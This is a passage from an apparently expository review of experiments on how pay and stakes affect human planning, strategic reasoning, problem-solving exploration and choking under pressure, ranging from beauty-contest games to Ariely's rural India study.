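| −6 to 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.64 |
| −6 to 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.59 |
| −1,000 to 100 | 5 | 160 | 5.58 |
| −1,000 to 100 | 1 | 160 | 5.69 |

People clicked far more when they had more to gain from it. The price of a click mattered a lot in the small range but hardly at all in the large one. That makes sense, because a click worth 160 points is well worth buying at either price.

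The two conditions with the small range also give a fairly clean estimate of the effect of higher stakes. Cutting the price of a click from 5 points to 1 has the same effect on the best strategy as multiplying every reward by five and keeping the price the same. Players clicked about four times as often at the lower price, even though the average bonus was only 2 cents in one condition and 10 cents in the other.

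Comparing the small range with the large one isolates the effect of stakes less well. Besides multiplying the rewards, the large range adds an outcome that takes two dollars off the bonus, and it lowers the average value of a location from 0 to −200 points. People may look more carefully when they are afraid of a loss, as they seemed to do when drawing free samples. A better test would multiply every reward by the same number and keep the price of a click fixed.

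### How close people came to the best strategy

He and colleagues don't report how many clicks the best strategy would use, but we can work it out for one condition. In the small range, each location a player reveals can add at most 2 points to her score on average. If each click deducts 5 points, the best strategy is never to click. Players averaged 0.64 clicks per round, so they lost 3.2 points to get information that could add at most 1.3.

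The true average was probably a little lower. The researchers excluded 15 people who never clicked in any round, because they hadn't done any planning. Five of them were in this condition, where never clicking was the right choice. Some of the five may have realized this, while others may not have been paying attention.

People needed practice to adjust. Over the 35 rounds, the average number of clicks rose in both large-range conditions and fell in both small-range conditions. But of the 193 people in the analysis, 78 showed a significant trend in the direction that made sense for their condition, 25 showed one in the opposite direction, and 90 showed no significant trend.

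Players in the spaceship game are reminded of the stakes hundreds of times and see the result of every choice, while the students in Nairobi answered only two questions for a bonus. Someone who faces a high-stakes decision only once doesn't get this practice either. It's quite possible that people are better at learning how much planning helps than at judging it in advance. If so, stakes will have larger effects in experiments with many rounds than in experiments with a few questions.

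The number of clicks doesn't show how far ahead people look, since six clicks could all be on locations next to the start. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (He and Lieder, 2023) combined these data with an earlier experiment on where people click. In that experiment, it was best to look at the farthest locations first in some mazes and the nearest first in others. People gradually learned to look in the right places, so they do adjust how far ahead they look to what works best. Across the two experiments, though, only 224 of 382 people changed how they planned, and the rest showed no sign of learning.

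People find it even harder to discover a strategy they have never used. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, He and Lieder (2024) designed a maze whose best strategy they could calculate exactly. Each click deducted 1 point near the start, 3 points in the middle and 30 points at the far end. One branch always began with a gain and had two locations at its far end, one worth 50 points and the other −50.

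The best strategy is to use cheap clicks to find that branch and then spend 30 points to look at one of its two far locations. Without the expensive click, the player has an even chance of winning or losing 50 points, for an average of zero. With it, she is certain to win 50, for a net gain of 20. But that click costs thirty times as much as a nearby one, so it doesn't look worthwhile at first.

The share of the 349 players using this strategy rose from 0.8% on the first of 120 rounds to 29% on the last. The researchers had told everyone what score the best strategy could achieve, so players could tell they were falling short. Everyone earned the same 0.3 cents per point, and the average bonus was 56 cents. Higher pay might have made more of them keep experimenting, but they would still have had to think of buying the one click that looked too expensive.

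## How many rounds of an opponent's reasoning people follow

In an auction or a negotiation, unlike in the planning games, the best move depends on what other people will do, and they are trying to predict everyone else too. A person can follow this chain of predictions for one round or several, and economists have tested whether higher stakes make people follow it further.

### Two-thirds of the average

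The best-known test is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

Level-k reasoning is a model that counts how many rounds of "what will the other player think" a person works through. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks a number at random, so the average level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, so she guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that the others are at level 1 and guesses two-thirds of 33, or about 22. A level-3 player guesses about 15. (This ignores each player's own effect on the average, which is small in a large group.)

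Each further level cuts the guess by a third, so a level-10 player would guess less than 1. If everyone reasoned without limit, they would all guess 0. That is the game's equilibrium, meaning nobody could do better by changing only their own guess.

In practice, 0 is a bad guess, because the aim is to be only one step ahead of the others. If the average is 30, the winning number is 20, and someone who has reasoned all the way to 0 loses to someone who stopped after two rounds. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, nobody started at the equilibrium, and few players did in *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"* (Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, 1998).

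Camerer and Hogarth include a comparison in which the same three researchers raised the pay from $1 to $4 a round. Guesses moved slightly toward the equilibrium.

A shift like this has at least three possible explanations. A player who would have guessed 33 for a dollar may think for another round and guess 22. Or she may have been able to reason that far all along, but lowers her guess because she expects the others to think harder for 4 dollars. Or fewer people may make careless guesses. If a tenth of the players guess 80, which can never win, and the rest guess 25, the average is 30.5. If the careless players start paying attention and guess 25 too, the average falls to 25, even though nobody reasons further than the other players already did.

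### When to take another step

In the standard level-k model, each person has a fixed level, and multiplying all the payoffs changes nothing. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) lets the level depend on the stakes. In its model, a player takes another step of reasoning as long as the step is worth at least the effort it takes. The value depends on the game's payoffs, and the effort depends on how good the player is at this kind of reasoning.

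Higher stakes can have no effect over a wide range and then a large effect all at once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first step of reasoning costs a player 1 dollar's worth of effort, the second 2 dollars and the third 5. By the fourth she has spotted the pattern, so that step and all later ones cost only 1 dollar each. If each step is worth 3 dollars to her, she stops after two, and she still does if higher stakes make each step worth 4. At 5 dollars she takes the third step, finds the rest easy and follows the chain to the end.

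The player in this model is short-sighted. At 4 dollars a step, she would gain by completing the difficult third step to reach the easy ones after it, but she doesn't know they are easy until she gets there. The simpler model of when to stop thinking, by contrast, assumed that people know in advance how much more thought will help.

In the model, she also has to guess how far her opponent reasons. She plays at her own depth or one step beyond the depth she expects of her opponent, whichever is lower. If she can manage four steps but thinks her opponent will take only one, she plays at level 2. Raising her own stakes won't change that, but raising her opponent's might. If she thinks her opponent can reason further than she can, her own limit determines her level, so only her own stakes matter.

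A player's choice can also depend on what she thinks her opponent believes about her. If a strong chess player thinks her opponent takes her for a beginner, she should expect him to set a trap for beginners.

### A bigger prize for being one step ahead

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 students in Barcelona, using a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens, worth 5 euro cents each. A player who names exactly one less than the other earns a bonus of 20 tokens. If they name the same number, both get 10 extra tokens. Someone who ignores the other player would obviously choose 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11.

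In some rounds, the researchers raised the bonus from 20 tokens (1 euro) to 80 (4 euros). They also divided the students into two groups, either by subject (math and sciences or humanities) or by their score (high or low) on a test of logic puzzles. Students played against someone from their own group, someone from the other group, or a number that someone from the other group had chosen when playing against a member of that same group. They didn't learn any results until the end.

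| Group | Opponent | Average number, bonus of 20 | Average number, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math and sciences, or high scorers | Own group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| | Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| | Other group, playing within that group | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Humanities, or low scorers | Own group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| | Other group | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| | Other group, playing within that group | 16.9 | 15.5 |

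The larger bonus led students to choose lower numbers in all six comparisons, and each drop was statistically significant. Alaoui and Penta interpret this as students taking more steps of reasoning when they have more to gain from them.

That may be right, but the larger bonus also makes low numbers a better bet. A student who names 17 instead of 20 gives up 3 tokens for a chance at the bonus. Ignoring ties, this is worth doing for a 20-token bonus only if she thinks there is more than a 15% chance that the other player will name 18. For an 80-token bonus, a 4% chance is enough. So a student who reasoned equally far both times, but was unsure what the other player would do, might still name a lower number for the larger bonus.

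The averages are also hard to interpret because someone who picks at random averages 15.5, almost exactly what the humanities students and low scorers averaged with the larger bonus. They weren't all picking at random, since their most common choices were 18 and 17. But some of the drop could have come from students guessing in the hope of winning 4 euros. It would also be odd to conclude from their lower numbers that these two groups reasoned further than the others.

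Alaoui and Penta don't report response times, but Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2021) recorded them in eight versions of a similar game. *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2026) reanalyzes those data. A larger bonus made people take longer in five versions and less time in two, and made no difference in one. People who took longer also tended to make choices that required more steps of reasoning. These results moderately support the idea that a larger bonus makes people think more in this kind of game.

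The table also shows that people can change their numbers at the same stakes. With the smaller bonus, the math students and high scorers averaged 17.3 against their own group and 18.0 against people from the other group who were playing among themselves. They apparently expected those people to reason less far, so they stopped earlier to stay one step ahead. This difference nearly disappeared with the larger bonus. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected the other group to reason about as well as they did when the prize was large enough.

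Choosing 11, where the full chain of reasoning ends, earned the least in nearly every condition, and the best choices were usually 17 or 18. So in this game, as in the guessing game, a player can earn less by acting on the deepest reasoning she is capable of.

Alaoui and Penta also apply their model to an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt (2001). Two players each named a number from 180 to 300, and both received the lower of the two. The player with the higher number also paid a penalty to the other. The equilibrium is 180, because each player wants to name a number slightly below the other's. With a penalty of 5, about 80% of people chose numbers near 300, and with a penalty of 180, about 80% chose numbers near 180.

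More steps of reasoning could explain this enormous change, but so could a single step. Alaoui and Penta acknowledge that a player who expects the other to choose at random should name 290 when the penalty is 5 and 180 when it is 180. They prefer their own explanation partly because the single-step one requires most people to be at level 1, and other experiments have found that most people aren't.

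### Take the money or pass

In the centipede game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or passes. Suppose the piles start at $4 and $1, and both double whenever someone passes. Ann moves first, and each player has two turns.

| Who moves | If they take, Ann gets | If they take, Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | $4 | $1 |
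| Bob | $2 | $8 |
| Ann | $16 | $4 |
| Bob | $8 | $32 |
| Nobody (both always passed) | $64 | $16 |

At the last move, Bob gets 32 dollars if he takes and 16 if he passes, so he should take. If Ann expects that, she should take 16 dollars on the move before instead of ending up with 8. Bob should therefore take 8 dollars on the move before that, and Ann should take 4 dollars at the start. If both reason this way, they get 5 dollars in total, when they could have gotten 80 by passing every time.

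McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran a centipede game at low and high stakes and found no significant difference. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves nevertheless cite it as an example of higher stakes moving play toward the equilibrium. Both descriptions can be accurate if play moved in that direction, but by too little to rule out chance. According to Wang's lecture slides, *Dominance-Solvable Game* (2021), Rapoport and colleagues (2003) used much higher stakes, and many of their players took the money immediately. But their game had three players instead of two, so that result alone doesn't show that the higher stakes caused the change.

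Even a clear effect of stakes would be hard to interpret, because passing can be sensible. Some people may always pass, out of generosity or because they haven't thought about it. On her second turn, Ann can take 16 dollars. If she passes, she gets 64 dollars if Bob always passes and 8 dollars if he doesn't. Passing earns her more on average if the chance that Bob always passes is more than one in seven.

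Multiplying every amount by a hundred doesn't change that threshold, as long as Ann cares only about her average winnings. She might still take earlier at high stakes because she doesn't want to gamble with a large sum, or because she thinks fewer people will be generous with 3,200 dollars than with 32. Neither requires her to reason further backward. In another version that Wang describes, the total money stayed the same throughout, so passing couldn't make both players richer. Half of the players took at the first opportunity, which suggests that much of the passing in the usual game comes from the chance to share a larger sum.

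### Separating beliefs from choices

To find out why play changes, an experimenter has to ask people what they expect the other player to do, and vary each player's stakes separately. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves did both with 1,714 people online, about half of them in 2020 and the rest in a repeat of the experiment in 2026. Each person made one choice that could earn a bonus. The payoffs were percentage chances of winning a prize of either $2.50 or $22. Those who didn't win received $2, so either 50 cents or $20 was at stake.

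The table shows the chance of winning in the simpler of the two games. The letters were added for this report, and participants saw the options in random order.

| Your choice | Other player picks A | Picks B | Picks C | Picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Whatever the other player does, C is worse than B and D is worse than C, so choosing C or D is a mistake. If the other player picks at random, B gives the best chance (55%), so B is the level-1 choice. A is the best reply to B, so A is the level-2 choice and also the equilibrium. In the second game, the payoffs are slightly different, so C is the level-1 choice, B is level 2 and A is level 3, and only D is always a mistake.

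Each person's result depended on the choice of someone who was playing against a third person, so the researchers could raise one player's stakes without changing anything for the opponent. For example, some people played for $20 against opponents who were playing for 50 cents against a third person, who was also playing for 50 cents. Everyone knew how much their opponent could win.

The ranges below cover opponents with low and high stakes.

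| | 50 cents at stake | $20 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler game: chose A (level 2) | 32–37% | 50–57% |
| Simpler game: chose C or D (mistakes) | 26–28% | 15% |
| Harder game: chose A (level 3) | 14–16% | 14–15% |
| Harder game: chose B (level 2) | 32–34% | 43–48% |
| Harder game: chose D (mistake) | 11–12% | 6% |
| Average time, simpler game | 62–66 seconds | 82–97 seconds |
| Average time, harder game | 55–70 seconds | 94–114 seconds |

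People with $20 at stake took roughly 45% longer in both games, an increase similar to the one in Nairobi. In this experiment, their choices clearly improved. The level-2 choice became more common in both games, and mistakes became rarer.

People's predictions about their opponents help explain why. In the simpler game, opponents chose A 57% of the time when both players had $20 at stake, and 32% of the time when both had 50 cents at stake. But participants predicted a difference of only about two percentage points, so the expectation that others would think harder can't explain much of the improvement.

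A person's own stakes changed what she expected her opponents to do, even though the opponents were no different. In the simpler game, people with $20 at stake gave A about five percentage points more probability and the two mistakes about eight points less. Their expectations also became more accurate overall. If higher stakes only reduced slips in choosing, expectations would have stayed the same, so this is evidence that people thought more about the game. It isn't conclusive, because people could also earn the prize through accurate predictions, and those with more at stake may simply have answered that question more carefully.

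The larger change was in how many people made the best choice given their stated expectations. This share rose from between 40% and 50% with 50 cents at stake to between 60% and 70% with $20 at stake.

A rough calculation shows why they might not have bothered for 50 cents. In the simpler game, when both players had 50 cents at stake, people's average expectations already made A the best choice, but only by two percentage points. Choosing B instead would have cost them an average of 1 cent. With $20 at stake and the same opponents, the advantage of A was five points, worth about a dollar. (Individuals' expectations differed, so the average describes nobody in particular.)

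It is hard to separate making fewer mistakes from thinking more completely. Finding the best row of the table, given what a player expects the opponent to do, takes some arithmetic. People with more at stake may have spent their extra time on that instead of on another round of reasoning about what the opponent will think.

In the harder game, higher stakes didn't lead more people to make the level-3 choice, and people who took longer didn't make it more often either. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves suggest that the money wasn't enough to get people to the equilibrium there. But given how people played, the level-3 choice, A, wasn't the best one. Against opponents in the group where both sides had $20 at stake, A won 44% of the time on average and B won 46%. Where both sides had 50 cents at stake, A won 34% and B won 48%. Some of the people who chose B may have been unable to reason further,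 while others may have seen the next step and correctly judged that their opponents wouldn't get that far.

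## Whether higher pay widens or narrows the range of solutions tried

In the games above, players picked from a short list of options. Many problems don't come with a list, and the best solution may be a kind the person hasn't thought of. Higher pay could make people try more kinds of solution, since a good one is worth more to them. It could also make them stick to what they know, since a failed attempt costs them more.

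### The candle and the box of tacks

In a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker (1945), participants get a candle, a box of tacks and a book of matches, and have to fix the candle to the wall so that it burns properly and no wax drips on the table or floor. The solution is to tip out the tacks, tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this hard because the box is holding tacks, so they see it as a container and don't think to use it as a shelf. Duncker called this functional fixedness. The puzzle is easier when the box is empty and the tacks lie next to it.

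Glucksberg (1962) gave some men the easy version and others the hard one. Some of them worked for no prize, while others heard that the fastest quarter would win $5 each and the fastest man $20 (about $24 and $94 in 1997 money). Everyone had 15 minutes. Camerer and Hogarth give the results:

| Version | Solved it, no prize | Solved it, prize | Time, no prize | Time, prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (empty box) | 26 | 30 | 5.0 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
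| Hard (box full of tacks) | 22 | 16 | 7.4 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

The prize helped people with the easy version and hurt them with the hard one. Glucksberg found the same pattern when people had to recognize words. With familiar words such as "church", people competing for a prize took 34 seconds, compared with 47 for those who weren't. With unfamiliar words such as "vignette", they took 200 seconds, compared with 152.

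Zajonc (1965) proposed a general rule, which fits both tasks, that arousal makes people more likely to respond in whatever way comes most readily to them. If a prize arouses people, it should help those whose first idea is right and hinder those who need a second one.

But Glucksberg's prize rewarded speed, which gave participants a reason to pursue the first idea that looked workable. They wouldn't have had that reason if any solution within 15 minutes had earned the money. So the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of higher stakes when people can take their time.

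The result became famous after the writer Dan Pink used it in his book *Drive* to argue that money impairs creativity. Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2014), in *Incentives and creativity in groups*, tried to repeat it with 79 students in Bergen, Norway. They used only the hard version and offered 1,000 kroner (about $167) to the fastest student and 200 kroner to each of the next two. With the prizes, 72% of students solved the puzzle, compared with 77% without. Those who solved it took an average of 6.5 minutes with the prizes and 5.4 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. (The paper says that it left out three students who already knew the puzzle, but its total of 79 seems to include them.)

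Both differences are in the same direction as Glucksberg's, and the experiment was too small to rule out a large drop in the success rate. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect on that rate from 24 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. Ramm and colleagues also used a matchbox instead of a book of matches, which they couldn't easily find. A matchbox can hold up a candle too, so the students had a second way to solve the puzzle.

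Ramm and colleagues also gave the puzzle to 25 pairs of students, and every pair solved it. The pairs took 3.0 minutes on average with a prize and 3.4 without, again not a significant difference. Two people have two chances to think of the box, so a pair should be faster even if the partners never speak. To allow for this, the researchers matched up students who had worked alone and counted the faster time in each made-up pair. The made-up pairs averaged 4.4 minutes and the real pairs 3.2. Having someone to talk to seems to have helped more than the chance of winning $167. However, the pairs took part in a separate session, so chance differences between the groups could have affected the result.

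Other research has found that pay helps with puzzles of this kind. In an experiment by the psychologist Wieth and a co-author, participants worked on both insight problems, which require seeing the problem in a new way, and problems that people can solve step by step. An incentive increased the number they solved, but only if they didn't have to do a second task at the same time. Given this result and the failed replication, there is little reason to believe that money generally blocks insight. It may still do so when people have just learned to see the problem in the wrong way.

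### Nine easy problems and a tenth

The psychologist Abraham Luchins invented a way to teach people the wrong approach on purpose. He asked them to measure out an amount of water using three jugs. Suppose the jugs hold 10, 40 and 5 liters, and the target is 20. You fill the 40-liter jug, then pour off 10 liters once and 5 liters twice, which leaves 20. The next several problems have different numbers but can be solved the same way.

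Then the jugs hold 12, 50 and 4 liters, and the target is 8. The recipe leaves 30 liters, but filling the 12-liter jug and pouring off 4 gives the right amount. A child who had never seen the earlier problems might find this quickly, but people who have practiced the recipe tend to keep trying it.

McGraw and McCullers (1979) gave people nine problems of one type and then a tenth that required a new method. Some participants could earn about 10 cents, plus $2 more if they got every answer right (in 1997 money). According to Camerer and Hogarth's summary, these participants took 289 seconds to solve the tenth problem, while unpaid ones took 181. The paid participants took longer because they were slower to find the new method, not because they were checking their answers.

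The money in McGraw and McCullers's experiment probably made people spend longer on the same wrong idea. If they had recorded only time, they might have concluded that it made people think harder. But nerves could explain some of the delay, because most of the money depended on getting all ten answers right. Someone who had solved the first nine still needed the last one to earn any of the $2.

### Paying for each success or for the discovery

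Schwartz (1982) varied what he paid participants for. They pressed levers and had to work out the rule that decided which sequences of presses earned a reward. He paid some people 1.6 cents for every successful sequence, some $1.62 for discovering the rule, some for both, and some for neither. Some participants had already been through training, during which, in his view, they had settled into a fixed way of pressing the levers.

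| Payment | Rules discovered by people with training |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| For discovering the rule | 83% |
| For each success | 63% |
| For each success and for discovering the rule | 63% |

People without training discovered 95% of the rules, and it made no difference how Schwartz paid them.

Paying for each success might do harm by discouraging experimentation. To find out which presses matter, a participant has to leave some out or change their order, and many of those attempts will fail. If she already knows a sequence that works, each failed attempt costs her 1.6 cents. Someone who is paid only for finding the rule, or not paid at all, loses no money by failing. A person without training has no reliable sequence to give up, so experimenting costs her much less.

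The people who could earn both kinds of payment had the most money at stake, but they discovered fewer rules than the people who could earn only the $1.62. So in this experiment, the amount of money mattered less than whether a failed attempt cost the participant anything.

Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the findings that pay hurt performance to be controversial. The failure to repeat Glucksberg's result is a good reason to be careful with those of McGraw and McCullers and of Schwartz too. Schwartz's explanation is easier to accept than the others because it requires only that his participants did what he paid them to do, not that money had some strange effect on the mind.

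Pay may also narrow what people notice. In Bahrick (1954), paid participants learned the names of shapes in 16.9 attempts, compared with 19.6 for unpaid participants, but were worse at remembering the shapes' colors (6.1 against 7.6). Bahrick had told the unpaid participants not to try hard, so the money may not have caused either difference. Wieth found that an incentive made people remember more irrelevant information when they had to do two tasks at once, which suggests that pay doesn't always narrow attention.

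### When errors are expensive

In the studies so far, the people who were slow to change their method had one that had been working. Higher pay might make people change methods more often when their results are poor. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) tested this with 121 people at the University of Chicago.

On each turn, the computer showed a number called W, and the participant had to answer with a number between 1 and 1,000. The correct answer was 20 × W − 1,020, plus or minus a small random amount, so if W was 70, it was about 380. Participants didn't know this formula. They saw only a score:

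score = 500 − a × (error)²

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three values of a. An answer that missed by 50 scored 475 with a lenient value of 0.01, 375 with 0.05, and −750 with a harsh value of 0.5. Everyone played two rounds of 30 turns. Half of the participants earned one cent for each point above zero in their average score over 30 turns, up to $5. The others earned nothing for their scores.

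The researchers also measured how much people's answers varied in ways that W didn't explain. This unexplained variation is higher for participants who keep trying new rules than for those who always follow the same one.

| Penalty for errors | Average error, unpaid | Average error, paid | Unexplained variation in round 2, unpaid | Unexplained variation in round 2, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 211 | 141 | 140 | 74 |
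| Medium | 144 | 149 | 99 | 92 |
| Harsh | 181 | 199 | 137 | 150 |

With lenient penalties, pay reduced people's errors by a third and made their answers much more consistent. With harsh penalties, paid participants did slightly worse than unpaid ones and varied their answers slightly more. Pay did not significantly affect how long people took.

Hogarth and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A higher value of a makes the score more sensitive to errors, which helps people learn. (If a were zero, every answer would score 500 and nobody could learn anything.) But it also produces a lot of bad scores, which make people jump from one rule to another. They write performance as

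k × (b·a^λ − c·a)

where k is a constant and λ is between 0 and 1. The first term represents the learning and the second represents the jumping around. They assume that pay increases both b and c. Because a grows faster than a^λ, pay helps when a is below some critical value and hurts when it is above it. In other words, pay makes people more determined to stick with a rule when their scores are good and more determined to replace it when their scores are bad.

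Camerer and Hogarth's survey describes the harsh condition as a case where pay encouraged experimentation and lowered performance. The data support a weaker claim. Within the harsh condition, paid and unpaid people did not differ significantly in their errors or in how much their answers varied, but pay's effect on both measures differed significantly between the harsh and lenient conditions. Most of the contrast in variation comes from the lenient condition, where pay lowered it by an average of 64 points over the two rounds, compared with an average increase of only 10 points in the harsh condition.

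Even those 10 points may not reflect experimentation. Hogarth and colleagues point out that answers also vary when people stop paying attention. In the harsh condition, only 5% of participants had an average score above zero in the second round, and the paid group's average was about −27,000. Almost no one in the paid group had a realistic chance of earning money. Some participants may have been trying one rule after another, but others had probably given up.

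The model also doesn't fit the water jug results very well. The old recipe gives the wrong amount on the tenth problem, which is very clear negative feedback, so the model predicts that people with money at stake will look harder for another method. They may have done so, but they took longer to find it.

### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, ran a larger set of experiments, with 379 participants at Harvard Business School's laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In every round, they chose a location, price, color, and amounts of sugar and lemon from more than six million possible combinations. They then saw their profit and a comment from customers, for example that the lemonade was too sweet.

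Participants started with a letter from the previous manager, who recommended selling expensive green lemonade in the business district, with a lot of lemon and little sugar. He had tried several variations there but never another location. His strategy was decent, but the most profitable one was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school. Participants who moved to the school and kept the old recipe would do badly at first, because they had to change at least two other choices a lot before their profit matched what they could earn in the business district.

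The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of pay. One group earned a fixed wage of 50 cents per round, and another earned half of their profits from all 20 rounds. A third group earned half of their profits from the last ten rounds and nothing for the first ten.

| | Fixed wage | Half of all profits | Half of profits in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 | 46 | 47 |
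| Share of first 10 rounds spent outside the business district | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| Share of participants at the school in the last round | 60% | 40% | Over 80% |
| Average profit in the last round | $1.20 | $1.11 | $1.40 |

People paid only for the last ten rounds explored the most and got the best results. People paid a share of every round's profit spent more of their effort fine-tuning the old manager's recipe, and they gave up sooner when they tried somewhere else.

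The comparison between the first two groups is closest to the usual experiment on pay. Here, a share of the profits seems to have made people less likely to find the school, but the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.09). The differences between the third group and each of the other two are much more certain.

People on the fixed wage could experiment without losing money, as could the third group in the first ten rounds, which were unpaid. All participants got a table for writing down their choices and profits, but 55% of people on the fixed wage kept careful records, compared with 82% of the third group. The reward for the final result seems to have given the third group a reason to search systematically.

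### Why a larger share of the profits might not help

An example with made-up numbers shows why the timing of the pay matters. Suppose the old recipe earns a profit of $1 per round. A participant is considering trying other locations for five rounds, during which she will earn only 40 cents per round. If she finds something better, she will earn $1.40 per round afterwards; otherwise, she will go back to the old recipe.

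If she gets half of all profits, the five rounds of experiments cost her $1.50. If they succeed, she gains $3.00 over the remaining 15 rounds, so she should try only if she thinks her chance of success is above 50%. If she gets half of the profits from only the last ten rounds, the experiments cost her nothing and could earn her an extra $2.00, so they are worthwhile if they have any chance of success.

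As in the price searches, multiplying all these amounts by a hundred changes neither answer if she cares only about her average earnings, because the cost of experimenting and the possible gain both grow a hundredfold.

But most people care about risk, so higher stakes are more likely to discourage exploration than to encourage it. Suppose the participant thinks she has a 60% chance of ending up $1.50 better off and a 40% chance of ending up $1.50 worse off. Many people would take that bet, but far fewer would take it if the amount were $150.

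Experiments with gambles suggest that higher stakes often make people more cautious. Of the 13 studies of risky choices in Camerer and Hogarth's survey, 8 found that people became more cautious when more real money was at stake, 2 found that they became less cautious and 3 found no difference. In Hogarth and Einhorn (1990), people choosing between possible gains made the cautious choice 40% of the time when the gambles were worth about 12 cents on average, and 73% of the time when they were worth about $12. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade stand experiment, among people who were paid half of all their profits, those who disliked risk more were less likely to find the best strategy.

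Together, these results suggest that Ederer and Manso would have seen even less exploration if they had raised the stakes for that group. Their experiment didn't test this, because it varied the form of the pay and not its size.

The experiment also tested what happens when people have more to lose from early failure. In one version, participants earned half of the profits from the last ten rounds, but the session ended early if they made less than $8 in the first ten. They could reach $8 by following the old manager's advice. Of the 71 people in this version, 45% found the best location. In another version with 78 people, anyone whose session ended early received $2.50, and 65% found the best location. The threat of being cut off removed much of the advantage of the ten free rounds, and a small payment for failure restored some of it.

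One objection is that Ederer and Manso designed the task so that exploring would help. The old recipe was mediocre, and the manager mentioned in the letter that nobody had tried the other locations. If the old manager had already found the best strategy, the same pay scheme would have encouraged people to waste half the session. The experiment shows how pay affects the amount people explore, but people still have to judge whether exploring is a good idea.

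The pay scheme might also work as a hint. Someone who hears that the first ten rounds don't count may conclude that the experimenter wants her to try things out in them. Ederer and Manso report that their results held up when they checked for this. In a second experiment, about prospecting for gold, they controlled what people believed about their chances and again found that tolerating early failure encouraged exploration.

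Researchers in China and Singapore have registered an independent repetition of the lemonade experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with the same three kinds of pay. The study began in March 2025, has a planned end date of April 2026, and is listed as ongoing in the registry.

### Prizes for the best result

Some kinds of pay should make people take more risks. If only the top two out of 50 people win anything, tenth place earns the same as last place. A participant who expects to finish tenth with the usual method might as well try something unusual. In this case, a larger prize should widen the range of solutions people try.

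Ashton's study of bond ratings, where only the top two performers won a prize, provides some evidence for this. The prize made scores more varied among people with a formula, as we would expect if some of them abandoned it to get ahead of the others. But it made scores less varied among people without one, perhaps because they had no safe method to abandon and the prize only gave them a reason to be more careful.

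Glucksberg also gave prizes only to the fastest men. This should have encouraged risky ideas, but fewer of the men offered prizes thought of using the full box as a shelf. Being willing to try an unusual idea doesn't help much if it never comes to mind. Camerer and Hogarth noted in their survey that nobody had yet investigated very carefully whether prizes for top performers make people take more risks.

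## When very high pay makes performance worse

People choke under pressure when they know what to do but do it worse because so much depends on it. This differs from the failure in the last section, where money sometimes made people cling to a method that had stopped working. The best-known evidence that very high pay can cause choking comes from three experiments that Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues reported in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, a 2005 working paper published in a journal in 2009.

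### Six games in rural India

In late 2002, 87 residents of a rural town in India played six games each. About half owned a television, none owned a car, and a quarter had no formal education. They played one at a time, with research assistants from a college in Madurai who didn't know what the experiment was meant to show.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three pay levels. A "very good" score earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, a "good" score earned half as much, and anything lower earned nothing. Although 400 rupees was about $8, the average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month. Someone with six very good scores at the highest level would have won 2,400 rupees, or nearly five months' spending.

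The table shows average winnings as a percentage of the most a player could win. The last column compares the people playing for 400 rupees with everyone else.

| Game | What the player had to do | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | Fit nine metal pieces into a frame | 27% | 38% | 5% | <0.001 |
| Simon | Repeat a sequence of flashing lights | 48% | 47% | 24% | 0.004 |
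| Labyrinth | Tilt a box to steer a ball past holes | 43% | 27% | 16% | 0.008 |
| Roll-Up | Move two rods to drop a ball into the farthest hole | 23% | 22% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Recall | Name the last three digits when a list suddenly stops | 54% | 55% | 40% | 0.12 |
| Dart Ball | Throw tennis balls at the center of a target | 18% | 32% | 22% | 0.76 |

Across all six games, players won 35% of the possible money at the lowest pay level, 37% at the middle one and 20% at the highest. They reached the very good standard in 26%, 22% and 6% of games. The drop at the highest level is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Players at that level still earned the most, about 470 rupees on average, compared with about 90 at the middle level.

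The evidence for individual games is weaker. The decline is statistically significant in only three of the six, and in Dart Ball, people playing for 400 rupees won a larger share than people playing for 4. Ariely and colleagues write that higher incentives led to worse performance in eight of the nine tasks across their three experiments, but that count includes the three games in which the decline could be due to chance. They also found no significant evidence that the effect of pay differed between games, so the Dart Ball result doesn't show that high pay is harmless in throwing games. The experiment had only about 29 people at each pay level, too few to draw firm conclusions about any one game.

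The cutoffs for payment also make some declines look larger than they were. In the Recall game, the share of people with a very good score fell from 43% at the lowest pay level to 21% at the highest. But the average number of correct answers fell only from 4.9 to 4.6 out of 14.

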